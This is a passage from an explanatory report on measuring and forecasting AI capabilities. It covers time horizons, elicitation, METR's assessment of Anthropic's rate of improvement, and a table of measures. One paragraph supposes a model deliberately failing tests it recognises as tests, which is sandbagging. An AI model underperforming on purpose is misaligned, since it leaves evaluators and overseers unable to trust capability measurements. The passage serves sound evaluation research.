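A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, but an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If the curve keeps its shape, the 90% horizon would be about 18 minutes. As with the choice between pass@1 and pass@k, the right figure depends on whether a user can check the result and try again.

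Time horizons also become unreliable when a model completes nearly every task, because few tasks are then long enough to show where it fails. Adding tasks that take experts days is slow and expensive. The tasks also need clear instructions and a way to score the results, so a model may do worse on ordinary work, where goals are vague and other people are involved.

Poor elicitation affects both measures. A low score may mean that the model lacks a skill, or that the evaluators gave it too few tokens, the wrong tools or an unhelpful prompt. Evaluators can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by trying several set-ups and reporting the best result, but someone may find a better method after the model's release.

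A model might also deliberately do badly when it detects that it is being tested. If it could solve 80% of the tasks but failed half of those on purpose because it recognised them as tests, it would score 40%. Further training on similar tasks, with a reward for success, might expose the hidden skill, but it takes time and requires access to the weights or a training service. One advantage of measuring pretraining loss is that a base model has had no reward training that could teach it to hide what it can do.

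### METR's assessment of Anthropic's rate of improvement

Evaluators can also measure how fast a company's models are improving. In its November 2026 assessment, METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the company's research.

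This kind of rate includes gains from any source, whether pretraining, RL or longer answers. A company can use it to see that its next model may arrive sooner or be more capable than planned, but not to tell which skills the model will have.

A change in the rate of improvement also takes time to measure. Suppose each model's index score has a standard error of 2 points and the usual rate of improvement is 14 points a year. Two models released three months apart should differ by 3.5 points, or by 7 if the rate has doubled. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so one pair of models can't reliably distinguish the two rates. Over a full year the expected gains would be 14 and 28 points, which would make the doubling obvious, but only after it had lasted a year. More models and more tests would shorten the delay.

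Outsiders depend heavily on the company for this kind of evidence, as the redactions in METR's assessment show. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research skills and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Internal evidence can be weak. That risk report also cited a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

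### When each measure can be used

| Measure | Before RL | During RL | After RL | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out worked solutions | Ranks SFT models trained on the same dataset | Not tested as a forecast | Not tested as a forecast | Token probabilities, solutions |
| Statistics on expert solutions | Forecasts later checkpoints | Forecasts later checkpoints | Ranks finished models | Token probabilities, expert solutions, some benchmark scores |
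| pass@k at large k | Forecasts average scores | Shows whether the range of solved problems is shrinking | Shows what repeated attempts can achieve | Many samples, a checker |
| Checkpoint tournament | Picks a checkpoint, but untested with RL | No | No | Token probabilities from every candidate |
| Curve fitted to early RL | No | Forecasts the trained skill | No | Scores and compute records from the run |
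| Gains of an existing tuned model | Forecasts which problems will improve | No | No | A tuned version of the same base model |
| Success on separate steps | Not yet shown to help | No | No | Separate tests of each step |
| Benchmark index | Measures the base model, with formatting problems | Measures checkpoints | Measures the finished model | Ability to run the model |
| Time horizon | Poor fit, since base models rarely work as agents | Measures checkpoints, at high cost | Measures the finished model | Ability to run the model as an agent, tasks timed with experts |
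| Rate of improvement | Warns about future models in general | No | Requires results from several models | Results over time, ideally including unreleased models |
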